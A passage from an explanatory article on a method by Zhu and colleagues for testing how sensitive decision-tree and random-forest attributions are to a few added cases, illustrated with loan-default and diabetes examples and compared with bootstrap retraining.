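Two new applicants cannot make this negative, but three can if they all have high incomes and default, which raises leaf A's rate to 13/103 = 0.126. Zhu and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison for rankings, although they use the simpler check for overlapping ranges in their experiments.

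These ranges measure how sensitive an explanation is to a few more cases, and their width depends on how many cases the analyst chooses to add. They are not confidence intervals. Even if the leaves had been fixed in advance, the income attribution would have a standard error of 0.032 and a 95% interval of about 0.13 to 0.25, far wider than the range for two new applicants.

They can nevertheless show which parts of an explanation are fragile. In a tree that predicts diabetes, Zhu and colleagues examined a patient for whom blood glucose and body mass index were the main reasons for a negative prediction. With two extra cases, the size of the attribution ranged from 0.133 to 0.141 for glucose and from 0.122 to 0.135 for body mass index. These ranges overlap, so the order of the two was uncertain, but both stayed well above the next variable, age, which reached at most 0.073. A doctor could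 report the two main factors without ranking them.

The team also compared the widths of the ranges with how much the attributions changed when they retrained the models on 100 bootstrap samples. For random forests on four data sets, the variables ranked similarly on both measures, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.92. For single trees, the correlations were only 0.36 to 0.57. One likely reason is that retraining can change a single tree's splits and therefore the weights in the equations above, which the method keeps fixed.
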